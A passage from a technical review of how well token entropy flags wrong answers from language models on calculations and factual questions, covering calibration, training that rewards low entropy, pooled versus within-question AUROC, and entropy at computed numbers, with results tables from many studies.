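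Dividing entropy by answer length breaks its connection with accuracy. If a calibrated model's answers to a question always have three tokens and average 0.1 nats per token, the total entropy is 0.3 nats, which guarantees at least 74% accuracy. With ten tokens, the same average gives a total of 1 nat and guarantees only 37%. Mean token entropy can still rank answers well in practice, but calibration directly justifies using it only when the answers are equally long.

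### Confidence given the derivation

Most models now write out a derivation before they give a number, so the entropy of the final digits measures confidence given that derivation. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models pick random numbers, Gu, De and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning before reading the probabilities, because a model may already have settled on a number while reasoning.

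The entropy of the answer to a question $q$ splits into two parts:

$$H(A \mid q) = H(A \mid q, C) + I(A; C \mid q)$$

Here $A$ is the answer and $C$ is the derivation. $H(A \mid q, C)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once the derivation is complete, and the mutual information $I(A; C \mid q)$ is the uncertainty that the derivation removes. A filter on the final digits measures only the remaining uncertainty. In the earlier example of 12 × 2 × 5, the model is equally likely to write 24 or 26 for the first product. The answer therefore has an entropy of 0.693 nats before the derivation and about zero after it, whether the model ends at 120 or 130.

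More reasoning can therefore lower entropy and make the answer worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer, 120, a probability of 0.4, and gives 110 and 130 a probability of 0.3 each. The entropy is 1.089 nats. If the model makes a mistake in its next step that shifts the probabilities to 0.98 for 130 and 0.02 for 120, the entropy falls to 0.098 nats and the right answer becomes 20 times less likely. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that, in general, a fall in entropy does not by itself imply that the right answer has become more probable.

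Low entropy and correctness go together under a proposed condition called the stepwise informativeness assumption. It requires that the steps that lower the entropy of the answer also raise, on average, the log-probability of the correct answers. Individual steps may still mislead, so the condition would explain why a filter works across many questions, but it does not guarantee that a particular derivation is correct.

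Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested whether the right answer becomes more probable as entropy falls, using sixteen open models and four sets of reasoning problems. It did not reliably do so in base models, which have only learned to predict text. The link was generally stronger after further training on worked solutions or with reinforcement learning, but it could weaken when problems were too hard for the model. They argue that a model learns from ordinary text which answers tend to follow which arguments, whether or not the answers are true, whereas training on correct worked solutions ties the argument to the right answer.

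### Probabilities that ignore the stated odds

Standard language-model training gives some reason to expect calibration, because the loss is lowest when the model's next-token distribution matches that of the training text. But text can be wrong, so even a perfect match would calibrate the model to the text rather than to the truth. If 30% of the pages that give a city's population use an outdated figure, a model that matched them would give that figure a probability of about 0.3.

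Later training can weaken even this kind of calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on seven benchmarks. Fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the same kind of loss, gave well-calibrated confidence, but reinforcement learning and training on preferences between pairs of answers both made the model overconfident.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler case in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, using prompts that stated the odds. One prompt described a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles and stopped just before the colour of the drawn marble. The calibrated probability of red is 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. The entropy should have been 0.693 nats but was about 0.02, low enough to pass almost any filter.

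The same problem appeared in all twelve models tested, across marbles, word problems and draws from a range of whole numbers. On the marbles and word problems, a fixed rule that gave 70% to the more numerous option came closer to the correct odds than any of the models. The order of the options and the words used also affected the answers. GPT-4o mini, for example, often chose whichever colour came first. Among the open models, the chat versions had lower entropy than the base versions, by an average of 0.35 nats on marbles, 0.25 on word problems and 0.82 on number draws.

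These models are old, but Gu and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer ones. They asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, without reasoning first. The base version of OLMo 3 7B gave each digit between 5.7% and 13.6%, while the version trained to reason gave 69% to the digit 3. The entropy calculated from these distributions drops from 2.26 nats (the maximum is 2.30) to 1.01. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3 always wrote 42.

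Both studies are indirect evidence about filters. A marble draw has no correct answer, and a chat model may treat the prompt as a request for the most likely colour. But the results show that entropy can be low even when the information in the prompt leaves the outcome highly uncertain. This would affect a filter most on forecasts and estimates, and least on calculations, where one answer is certain.

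### Digits inherited from training text

Benford's law describes the leading digits of many real-world figures, such as populations and accounts. The leading digit is $d$ with probability $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew towards small digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text and asked in *Benford's Curse* whether models reproduce it where it doesn't belong.

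Six open models all wrote too many small digits when tested on seven kinds of calculation, with over 1,000 problems each, whose correct answers contain every digit equally often. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. The skew was stronger among its mistakes, where the first wrong digit in an answer closely followed Benford's law. Some mistakes were very simple. One model correctly reduced an equation to 366k = 5856 and then wrote 161 instead of 16.

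The preference for small digits emerged mainly in the last layers of the models. Shao and colleagues then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. This corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers, depending on the model and task, but it also made others wrong, so overall accuracy changed by no more than 1.4 percentage points. The corrections suggest that these neurons cause some errors. Shao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the training text caused the preference, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

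They did not measure how the bias affects an entropy filter, but a rough calculation suggests that it matters mainly in close calls. A model that had no information about a leading digit and followed Benford's law would have an entropy of 1.99 nats, against 2.20 for nine equally likely digits. Any sensible filter would reject both. If the calculation instead leaves a model evenly split between 1 and 8, weighting the two digits by Benford's law gives the 1 a probability of 0.85 and lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.414 nats. The 1 is still right only half the time if the correct digits are evenly distributed.

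The same preference would improve calibration on city populations, because they start with 1 more often than with 8. So a model can be well calibrated on real-world figures but overconfident on the results of arbitrary sums.

### False information in the prompt

A model that reads a wrong figure in its prompt may repeat it with high confidence. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested the effect of false passages. They took 3,000 questions from two collections that come with supporting passages, and had a language model rewrite the passages to include plausible errors. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the true passage and 15 times with the false one.

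The false passages made many answers consistently wrong. Zhou and colleagues examined questions that a model answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage but less than 40% of the time with a false one. Uncertainty stayed low on these questions in all three models, whereas a useful warning signal would have risen. Its distribution also narrowed and shifted downwards.

They measured certainty from the raw scores of the leading tokens, treating high scores as strong evidence, rather than from token entropy. They averaged only the most certain tokens in each response, so other tokens may have become less certain. One of their examples includes enough scores to estimate entropy. Asked who was president of the United States, Qwen2.5 7B began its answer with "Joe". After a passage naming an invented "Oliver Trump", it began with "Ol". The five leading scores imply an entropy of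 about 0.09 nats in the first case and less than 0.0001 in the second, so the model was more certain of the false name than of the true one.

The low entropy is accurate in a sense, since there is little doubt about what the passage contains. It measures confidence given the prompt, just as the entropy of a final number measures confidence given the derivation. A filter can therefore detect uncertainty about what a document contains, but not an error in the document itself. A model may also copy a figure correctly, with low entropy in its digits, but attach it to the wrong year, unit or population.

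### Training that rewards low entropy

If confident answers tend to be right, developers can try to make a model more accurate by training it to be more confident. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. The model writes several responses to each question, and training reinforces those with the lowest mean token entropy, without using the correct answers. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 11.0% to 27.0% on problems from AIME, a harder competition. Training that rewarded only correct formatting of the answer reached 77.4% and 15.6%, so formatting explains only part of the gain.

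Similar methods appeared at about the same time. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues minimized entropy through fine-tuning, through reinforcement learning and while the model generated its answer. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their reinforcement-learning version matched or beat standard methods trained on 60,000 examples with known answers. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues instead rewarded self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform.

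An invented example shows how such training can raise accuracy but make the filter useless. On 80 of 100 questions, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, an entropy of 0.500 nats. On the other 20, it gives a wrong answer 0.6 and the right one 0.4, an entropy of 0.673 nats. Sampled answers are right 72% of the time. Taking the most probable answer to each question and rejecting those with entropy above 0.6 nats would leave 80 answers, all correct. Training then moves all the probability to the most probable answer on every question. The accuracy of sampled answers rises to 80%, but the entropy is now zero on all 100 questions, so no threshold can separate the 20 wrong answers from the 80 right ones.

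Real training is less extreme, and it does more than sharpen the distribution. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, and the model wrote longer solutions. The tests used greedy decoding, so the gain cannot come from fewer unlucky samples.

Training can make a model overconfident even when it doesn't reward confidence directly. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that if training rewards only correct answers and has no term that keeps entropy up, the best possible strategy puts all the probability on a single correct response. This is harmless on the training questions, where that response is correct, but it becomes a problem if the model is just as certain on new questions, where its answer may be wrong.

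Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring a weakened filter in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with known answers and compared the mean log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher values. Training raised the values for both groups and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a small reward for low entropy worsened both the overconfidence and the narrowing of the gap. A small reward for high entropy reduced them.

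This is good evidence of a problem, but Jin and colleagues measured log-probability instead of entropy, and a smaller gap between averages does not necessarily mean a worse ranking. The AUROC can stay the same if the values within each group also move closer together. The rise in both groups is a more certain problem, because a threshold set before training would accept more wrong answers.

Their results also suggest that a model can become more accurate without losing entropy. Ordinary training raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 20.4% to 45.0%, with a final mean entropy of 0.02. A version of the training that held entropy near its original level reached 45.4% accuracy, with a final mean entropy of 0.31.

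Zhao and colleagues, however, found evidence that rewarding a confidence score need not destroy its ability to separate right responses from wrong ones. On MATH500, self-certainty separated them better in a model trained on self-certainty than in one trained on correct answers, even though the first model was more confident overall. But the result may not carry over to entropy. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are, while entropy depends mostly on the few likely ones. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low entropy instead, training collapsed. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) similarly reports that, with 16 or more responses per question, rewarding low entropy soon led to falling accuracy, while rewarding self-certainty remained stable but brought little improvement.

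A direct test would compare the AUROC of mean token entropy on the same questions before and after training that rewards low entropy, but such a comparison does not appear to have been published. Prabhudesai and colleagues show that average accuracy and confidence rise together during training. Filtering depends instead on whether the model, at a given point in training, is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

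Prolonged training on self-generated rewards can give a model's answers low entropy even when they are wrong. In one such method, the model rewards itself for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the most probable answer towards a probability of 1, whether it is right or wrong. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), such training often helps at the start, but later the model's reward keeps rising while its accuracy falls. In the worst cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem, and an entropy filter would accept them all. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse to wrong majority answers. Performance stabilized when the researchers removed these from the training signal.

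That remedy requires knowing which answers are wrong. Developers who know this can also make the reward for confidence depend on correctness. For example, *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) penalizes wrong answers more heavily when their entropy is low.

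## How well does entropy separate right from wrong answers to calculations?

Published AUROCs for entropy on maths problems range from about 0.5, which is chance, to nearly 0.8. The models and problems differ, but much of the range comes from which answers a study compares. Entropy is moderately good at cross-question discrimination, which means distinguishing questions the model usually gets right from questions it usually gets wrong. Filtering one answer to each of many questions depends on this. Entropy is often no better than chance at within-question discrimination, which means distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. This is what someone needs to pick a right answer from 20 answers to one question.

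The measurements come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the leading closed models.

### One answer to each question

Liu (2026) reports the test closest to everyday filtering in *The Alignment Tax*. Qwen3-14B answered 500 grade-school math questions from GSM8K, once each with greedy decoding, and got 78 wrong (84.4% accuracy). Because there is only one response per question, every comparison between a right and a wrong answer involves two different questions. Mean token entropy over the response had an AUROC of 0.706, and maximum token entropy had 0.724. Both figures have 95% confidence intervals about 0.14 wide, so the difference between them means little.

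Liu also gives the accuracy of an entropy filter at several levels of coverage. The counts below follow from those percentages.

| Coverage | Answers accepted | Wrong answers among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 78 | 84.4% |
| 80% | 400 | 45 | 88.7% |
| 50% | 250 | 17 | 93.2% |
| 30% | 150 | 12 | 92.0% |

Rejecting the half of the answers with the highest entropy removes 61 of the 78 errors, but also 189 of the 422 right answers. A stricter threshold doesn't help. Of the 150 answers with the lowest entropy, 12 are still wrong, so accuracy falls from 93.2% to 92.0%.

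Response length separated right from wrong answers better than entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.849 on its own. Keeping the shorter half of the responses gave 96.0% accuracy, or 10 errors instead of 17. Once length was known, entropy added nothing. Liu regards length as a sign of difficulty, since a model that fails at a step tends to write more. On grade-school calculations, someone without access to token probabilities could therefore build a better filter by counting tokens. Liu found that length did not predict correctness on factual questions, so it cannot replace entropy everywhere.

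Length also complicates the choice between mean and summed entropy. In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) scored the answers of nine open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Summed token entropy separated right from wrong answers better than mean token entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.671 against 0.618 on GSM8K and 0.786 against 0.693 on MATH, the larger set of competition problems from which MATH500 comes. They attribute the sum's advantage to length, because wrong answers tended to be longer and the advantage shrinks where right and wrong answers have similar lengths.

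That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sum and the mean would rank answers of equal length identically, whatever the reason for the sum's advantage elsewhere. The sum could also do better because of calibration, which ties accuracy to an answer's total entropy rather than its average per token. But Liu found that length alone beats entropy, so the sum probably works partly by counting tokens.

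More elaborate scores give similar results. *TokUR* (2025) presents a related token-level uncertainty score and applies it to the GSM8K answers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model. The score distributions for right and wrong answers peaked at clearly different values but overlapped.

### Why a pooled figure can mislead

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 20 responses to each of the 500 questions in MATH500 at a temperature of 1.0. They excluded 49 empty responses and ranked the other 9,951 in a single list.

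| Score | Average for right responses | Average for wrong responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |
| Largest rise from one token to the next | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
| Peak token entropy | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |

The entropies are in nats and are computed over the full vocabulary. Peak entropy is the worst at separating right from wrong answers, probably because right responses have high peaks too. An entropy of 3.147 nats corresponds to a choice among about 23 equally likely tokens, and a solution of several hundred tokens easily contains one choice of wording that is this uncertain.

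The AUROC of 0.746 pools the responses to all 500 questions, 20 for each, so it does not measure how well entropy picks the right response out of the 20 for a single question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate the problem with two questions that have ten responses each. A model gets the first question right nine times, and all ten responses score 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten responses score 0. Of the 100 possible pairs of one right and one wrong response, the right one has the higher score in 81 and the lower score in 1, and the scores tie in 18. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.9. The AUROC within each question is only 0.5, because all ten responses to that question have the same score.

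In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}\,A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}\,A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

$N_{\text{same}}$ is the number of right–wrong pairs in which both responses answer the same question, and $N_{\text{diff}}$ is the number in which they answer different questions. $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{diff}}$ are the fractions of those pairs in which the right response has the better score. With 200 equally hard questions, only one pair in 200 comes from the same question, however many responses each question has. Varied difficulty lowers that fraction further, because a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong has no right–wrong pairs of its own.

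In *REWIND*, very few right–wrong pairs come from the same question. Twenty responses can form at most 100 such pairs, and 463 questions had both right and wrong responses, so at most 46,300 pairs share a question. In separate runs at the same temperature, the model got about 48% of MATH500 right. At that rate, there are about 25 million pairs in total, and fewer than 0.2% share a question. The 0.746 therefore reflects almost entirely comparisons between different questions, as in Liu's test, and gives almost no information about how well entropy can choose among 20 responses to one question.

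A pooled AUROC is still the right figure for someone who filters single answers to many questions. It is misleading only as a measure of how well a score selects among answers to the same question.

### The two abilities measured separately

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues measured both abilities on the same responses. They used five open models and three sets of questions: the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 30 of AIME 2025 and the 198 of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Each model answered each question 512 times at a temperature of 0.6. That gave 660,480 responses, averaging about 10,000 tokens each, and 641,173 of the responses had a usable answer. They scored each response by its token entropy, calculated from the 20 most probable tokens and averaged over the whole response.

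Within-question discrimination was measured by calculating an AUROC for each question that had both right and wrong responses, then averaging over questions. Cross-question discrimination was measured with a concordance index, which is the probability that, of two questions the model gets right at different rates, the one with the higher rate has the lower average entropy. Chance is 0.5 for both measures, but the concordance index compares averages of hundreds of responses, so it is not interchangeable with a pooled AUROC.

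| Model | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.833 | 0.666 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.736 | 0.499 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.737 | 0.502 | 0.643 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.639 | 0.510 | 0.632 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.588 | 0.482 | 0.623 |
| Average | 0.707 | 0.532 | 0.664 |

For four of the five models, picking the response with the lowest entropy is about as good as picking one at random, though for Gemma 4-26B it may be slightly worse. Entropy is useful for choosing between responses to the same question only with the smallest Gemma model. The average pooled AUROC of 0.707 doesn't reflect this, because 99% of its pairs come from different questions. Among pairs from the same question, the right response had the lower entropy only 50.9% of the time.

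The table lists the models roughly from least to most accurate. With a majority vote over 256 responses, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 62% for Gemma 4-E4B and 91% for Gemma 4-26B. The pooled AUROC of entropy was 0.833 for the first model and 0.588 for the second. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in training as well as in accuracy. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that entropy will be a better filter for a more accurate model.

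Some of the cross-question advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which are the easiest to tell apart. Dropping them lowered the cross-question index for entropy from 0.664 to 0.608, which is still above the within-question index of 0.532 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.13).

Entropy probably separates right from wrong answers better across different questions than within the same question because questions vary in difficulty. A hard question can raise the entropy of every response to it, right or wrong. Two responses to the same question are equally affected by its difficulty, and one may be wrong because of a single step among thousands of tokens.

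The logit gap separated right from wrong answers better than entropy did. It is the log-probability of the most probable token minus that of the twentieth, averaged over the response. It reached 0.615 within questions and 0.740 across them, with a pooled AUROC of 0.799. If the top token has a probability of 0.98 and the twentieth has one in a million, the gap at that position is 13.8. If the twentieth has one in a billion, the gap is 20.7, but the entropy hardly changes. Self-certainty, which also depends heavily on improbable tokens, did about as well as the logit gap. Improbable tokens evidently carry information about correctness that entropy barely reflects. The gap can be calculated through any interface that returns the top 20 log-probabilities.

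### A result that seems to disagree

Entropy looks much better when Ding and colleagues compare right and wrong responses to the same question. For each of the 463 questions with both kinds of response, they averaged the token entropy of the right responses and of the wrong ones. The wrong responses had the higher average on 88% of the questions. Across all 463, the wrong responses' average was higher by a median of 84% and a mean of 112%.

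However, the 88% comes from comparing group averages, so it is not an AUROC. Choosing an answer requires comparing individual responses. Suppose a question has ten right and ten wrong responses, the entropies in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the within-question AUROC is only 0.65. The wrong group would still have the higher average 89% of the time, because averaging ten responses cancels much of the variation. If the groups contain 2 and 18 responses instead, a figure of 88% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73. *REWIND* therefore implies a within-question AUROC of roughly 0.65 to 0.75, which is close to the 0.666 for Gemma 4-E4B but well above the figures for the other four models.

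The way the responses were produced may account for much of the remaining difference. At a temperature of 1.0, sampling fairly often draws an improbable token, and one bad draw can ruin a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 48.1% of MATH500 right at that temperature and 66.8% at 0.25, so many of its errors at 1.0 probably came from such draws. After a bad draw, the text is harder to continue, which raises the entropy of later tokens. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and excluded the least probable tokens, which prevents many of these errors. Their models also wrote far longer responses. A long reasoning trace contains false starts and checks even when it ends in the right answer, so correct responses can also have high entropy.

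Entropy is least useful for catching errors on hard questions, where errors are most common. Ding and colleagues grouped the questions by how many of the 20 responses were right. Wrong responses had higher entropy on questions the model usually got right, and lower entropy on questions it usually got wrong. An error on an easy question departs from what the model normally writes, but an error on a hard question may be what it normally writes.

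A repair method based on these findings rewrites a response from a point just before its entropy peak. After the repairs, 22.4% of the MATH500 problems still had wrong answers. On manual inspection, a third of these responses, or 7.6% of all problems, had no clear spike in entropy. The other two thirds had a spike, but rewriting did not lead to the right answer. Right responses have spikes too, so these results don't show that a filter would catch two thirds of the errors.

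### Words, digits and the end of the response

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues also sorted the 6.6 billion tokens in their responses into types by the characters each token contains, and measured the entropy of each type.

| Type of token | Share of all tokens | Mean token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 42% | 0.535 |
| Formatting and punctuation | 23% | 0.238 |
| Mathematical symbols and variables | 20% | 0.163 |
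| Digits | 15% | 0.047 |

By these figures, words contribute about 70% of the total entropy and digits about 2%. Two responses can therefore differ in mean entropy because one has more prose and less algebra, even if the model was equally confident in every step.

Dropping tokens from the average did little to fix this. Without digits, the within-question AUROC of entropy rose only from 0.532 to 0.540. A small change was expected, since digits added almost nothing to the average. Giving words, formatting, symbols and digits equal weight worked slightly better, raising the within-question AUROC of the logit gap by 0.01 to 0.02 for four of the five models.

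The position of the tokens mattered more. Over the first 1,000 tokens, the cross-question index of entropy was 0.708, better than the 0.664 for the whole response. Over the last 1,000 tokens, entropy had a within-question AUROC of 0.589, against 0.532 for the whole response, and the AUROC improved in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The logit gap of the first 1,000 tokens had a within-question AUROC of 0.500, which is chance. The early tokens thus help to predict how hard a question is, but not whether a given attempt will succeed. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues use the early tokens to decide how many responses to generate and the late ones to weight the votes between them.

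Scoring only the final-answer tokens with the logit gap gave a within-question AUROC of 0.633, against 0.615 for the whole response. The final answer was the best of the segments compared for every model except Gemma 4-E4B. But it was worse than the reasoning or the closing summary at ranking questions by difficulty, so the best segment to score depends on the task. The 0.633 covers both whole-number answers on AIME and letter answers on GPQA-Diamond, so it is not specific to numeric answers.

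Deleting the answer from the last 1,000 tokens barely changed the within-question AUROC of the logit gap, which went from 0.626 to 0.628. The steps leading up to the answer must therefore carry much of the same signal.

Li and colleagues tested mean token probability, rather than entropy, as a filter across answers to different questions. Averaging over the answer alone instead of the whole response raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.742 on MATH but made almost no difference on GSM8K (0.611 and 0.609).

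How entropy changes over a response may also be informative. In *ERR+* (2026), a study of reasoning models on maths benchmarks, the running average of entropy fell more sharply in right responses than in wrong ones. In one example of a right response, it declined steadily after some initial exploration, while in a wrong one it stayed high. But the comparison pools responses to different questions, so the difference may partly reflect difficulty. A hard question could keep entropy high throughout a response, whether or not the answer is right.

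### Entropy at the computed numbers

If words dominate the average, an obvious remedy is to look only at numbers. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* does this for every calculation in a response, not only the last. It ignores numbers that already appear in the question, since the model merely copies them, and counts the rest as computed. The score depends on the least certain of these:

$$c = e^{-H_{\max}}$$

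$H_{\max}$ is the highest token entropy at any number the model computed. Confidence $c$ is 1 if the entropy was zero at every computed number, and 0.5 if the model split its probability evenly between two tokens at the number with the highest entropy.

The rule for finding computed numbers is crude. In the chicken problem, where 12 × 2 × 5 = 120, it correctly excludes 12, 2 and 5. But it would also exclude a calculated result that happened to be 12, and it would count the 3 in "Step 3" as computed.

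The study applied the score to two models, each trained in two ways. The standard training was fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The alternative also rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes confidence in wrong ones. The first two columns of figures below are the study's results. The last column shows how accurate a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 would be if 87% of all answers were right, which is close to these models' accuracy on GSM8K.

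| Model and training | Right answers with c above 0.5 | Wrong answers with c above 0.5 | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 20.12% | 24.43% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, confidence reward | 32.11% | 15.34% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard | 13.07% | 12.33% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, confidence reward | 16.72% | 10.37% | 91.5% |

After standard training, the entropy cutoff barely separates right answers from wrong ones. For Llama, a wrong answer is more likely to pass than a right one. The filter would reject about four fifths of all answers, and the rest would be less accurate than the full set. For Qwen, it would reject 87% of answers and raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. These models gave only one answer to each question, so the result can't be due to difficulty telling right and wrong answers to the same question apart.

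The cutoff also rejects most right answers, although the average digit has very low entropy. One reason is that the filter uses the maximum entropy over many numbers, so a single uncertain position is enough to reject an answer. Another is probably that entropy at a number can reflect a choice of what to write next. If a solution could begin with either of two calculations, the first digit is uncertain even when the model would get both results right.

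On GSM8K, Liu's entropy filter for Qwen3-14B accepted 33% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones at 30% coverage, almost exactly matching Llama's results with the confidence reward. Liu used all tokens and a model without this extra training. The poor results after standard training may therefore come from that training, which would fit the narrower gap between right and wrong responses that Jin and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning. They may also come from the restriction to numbers, and the two studies differ in too many ways to tell. A single cutoff is also weak evidence about a score as a whole, because it shows only how the most confident answers fare. A looser cutoff might still remove a group of mostly wrong answers.

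After the alternative training, entropy separates right from wrong answers much better for Llama and modestly better for Qwen, but the confidence reward may not account for all of the improvement. The alternative also changes the fine-tuning stage, where the model learns from descriptions of the reasoning that use variable names and contain no calculations, instead of from complete worked solutions. Because both stages change at once, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

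In a separate test, the new fine-tuning stayed the same and only the reward changed. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, across six sets of word problems.

| Model | No confidence reward | Average entropy | Minimum entropy | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.95 | 75.43 | 75.47 | 77.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.31 | 81.95 | 81.98 | 84.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 83.85 | 83.35 | 83.67 | 84.72 |
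| Qwen3 8B | 83.63 | 83.88 | 83.97 | 84.50 |

A reward based on the average entropy of the computed numbers did worse than using no confidence reward on three of the four models, by up to half a point. A reward based on the highest entropy among those numbers did best on all four. The study's explanation is that the many low-entropy numbers dilute the average and hide the one uncertain step. The differences are mostly small, and about 1.6 points of the largest gain, 2.2 points for Qwen2.5 7B, came from one test. This was TabMWP, a set of problems with tables, where accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.9%.

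These accuracies show which reward trains a better model, so they don't establish which score makes a better filter. They favour the maximum, whereas the mean clearly beat the maximum in *REWIND*. The two results are compatible because they concern different tokens. In *REWIND* the maximum is taken over the whole response and usually falls on a harmless word. Here it is taken over computed numbers, and one wrong number can spoil everything that follows.

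## How well does entropy flag wrong answers to factual questions?

A model can answer a factual question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" in one word, without intermediate steps, and writing out steps would add little if it had never learned the answer. The entropy of such an answer measures the model's uncertainty given only the question, whereas the entropy of a calculated answer often measures its uncertainty given a derivation that may already contain a mistake.

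Published AUROCs for entropy on trivia questions mostly lie between 0.7 and 0.9. They are closer to 0.6 on some other sets of short questions, and barely above chance for individual facts in longer texts. In most of these tests the model answered without reasoning first, but many newer models do reason first, even about trivia. In *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen3 models wrote about 200 to 310 tokens of reasoning before a seven-token answer. The entropy of such an answer depends on the reasoning before it.

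### The first token of the answer

If every possible answer starts with a different token, the first token determines the rest, so by the chain rule its entropy equals the entropy over whole answers. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. The first token has an entropy of 0.611 nats and the later tokens have none, so averaging over a three-token name would reduce the score to 0.204. Scoring only the first token avoids this, but it misses uncertainty between answers that start with the same token.

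In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang tested the method on 1,000 questions each from the PopQA and TriviaQA collections. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered each question once with greedy decoding, and a larger model marked the answers. For comparison, the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many agreed in meaning with the greedy one.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | AUROC, first-token entropy | AUROC, agreement among samples |
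|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 |

First-token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement among samples and 0.700 for asking the model to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100. Its lead over sampling was statistically significant in only three of the six cases, but it needs one answer instead of eleven. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so on these questions the first token captures most of the information that sampling provides. Length, which beat entropy on grade-school maths, accounts for at most 6.5% of the variation in the first-token score here.

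A filter could deliver less reliable answers on PopQA than on TriviaQA, despite the higher AUROCs on PopQA, because three quarters of the PopQA answers are wrong before filtering. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with equal spread, and the threshold accepts half of the right answers. With the average AUROC and accuracy for each collection, about 75% of the accepted answers would be right on PopQA and 82% on TriviaQA.

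### Averages over the whole response

Moslonka and colleagues tested two scores on four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Their entropy production rate is the plain mean of the entropies, while their trained score also counts the largest entropies. The trained score has 31 weights when it uses the top 15 log-probabilities, and they fitted these weights to graded TriviaQA answers. The figures are AUROCs.

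| Model | TriviaQA, plain mean | TriviaQA, trained | WebQuestions, plain mean | WebQuestions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.625 | 0.648 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.682 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4 | 0.782 | 0.854 | 0.652 | 0.666 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.654 | 0.726 |

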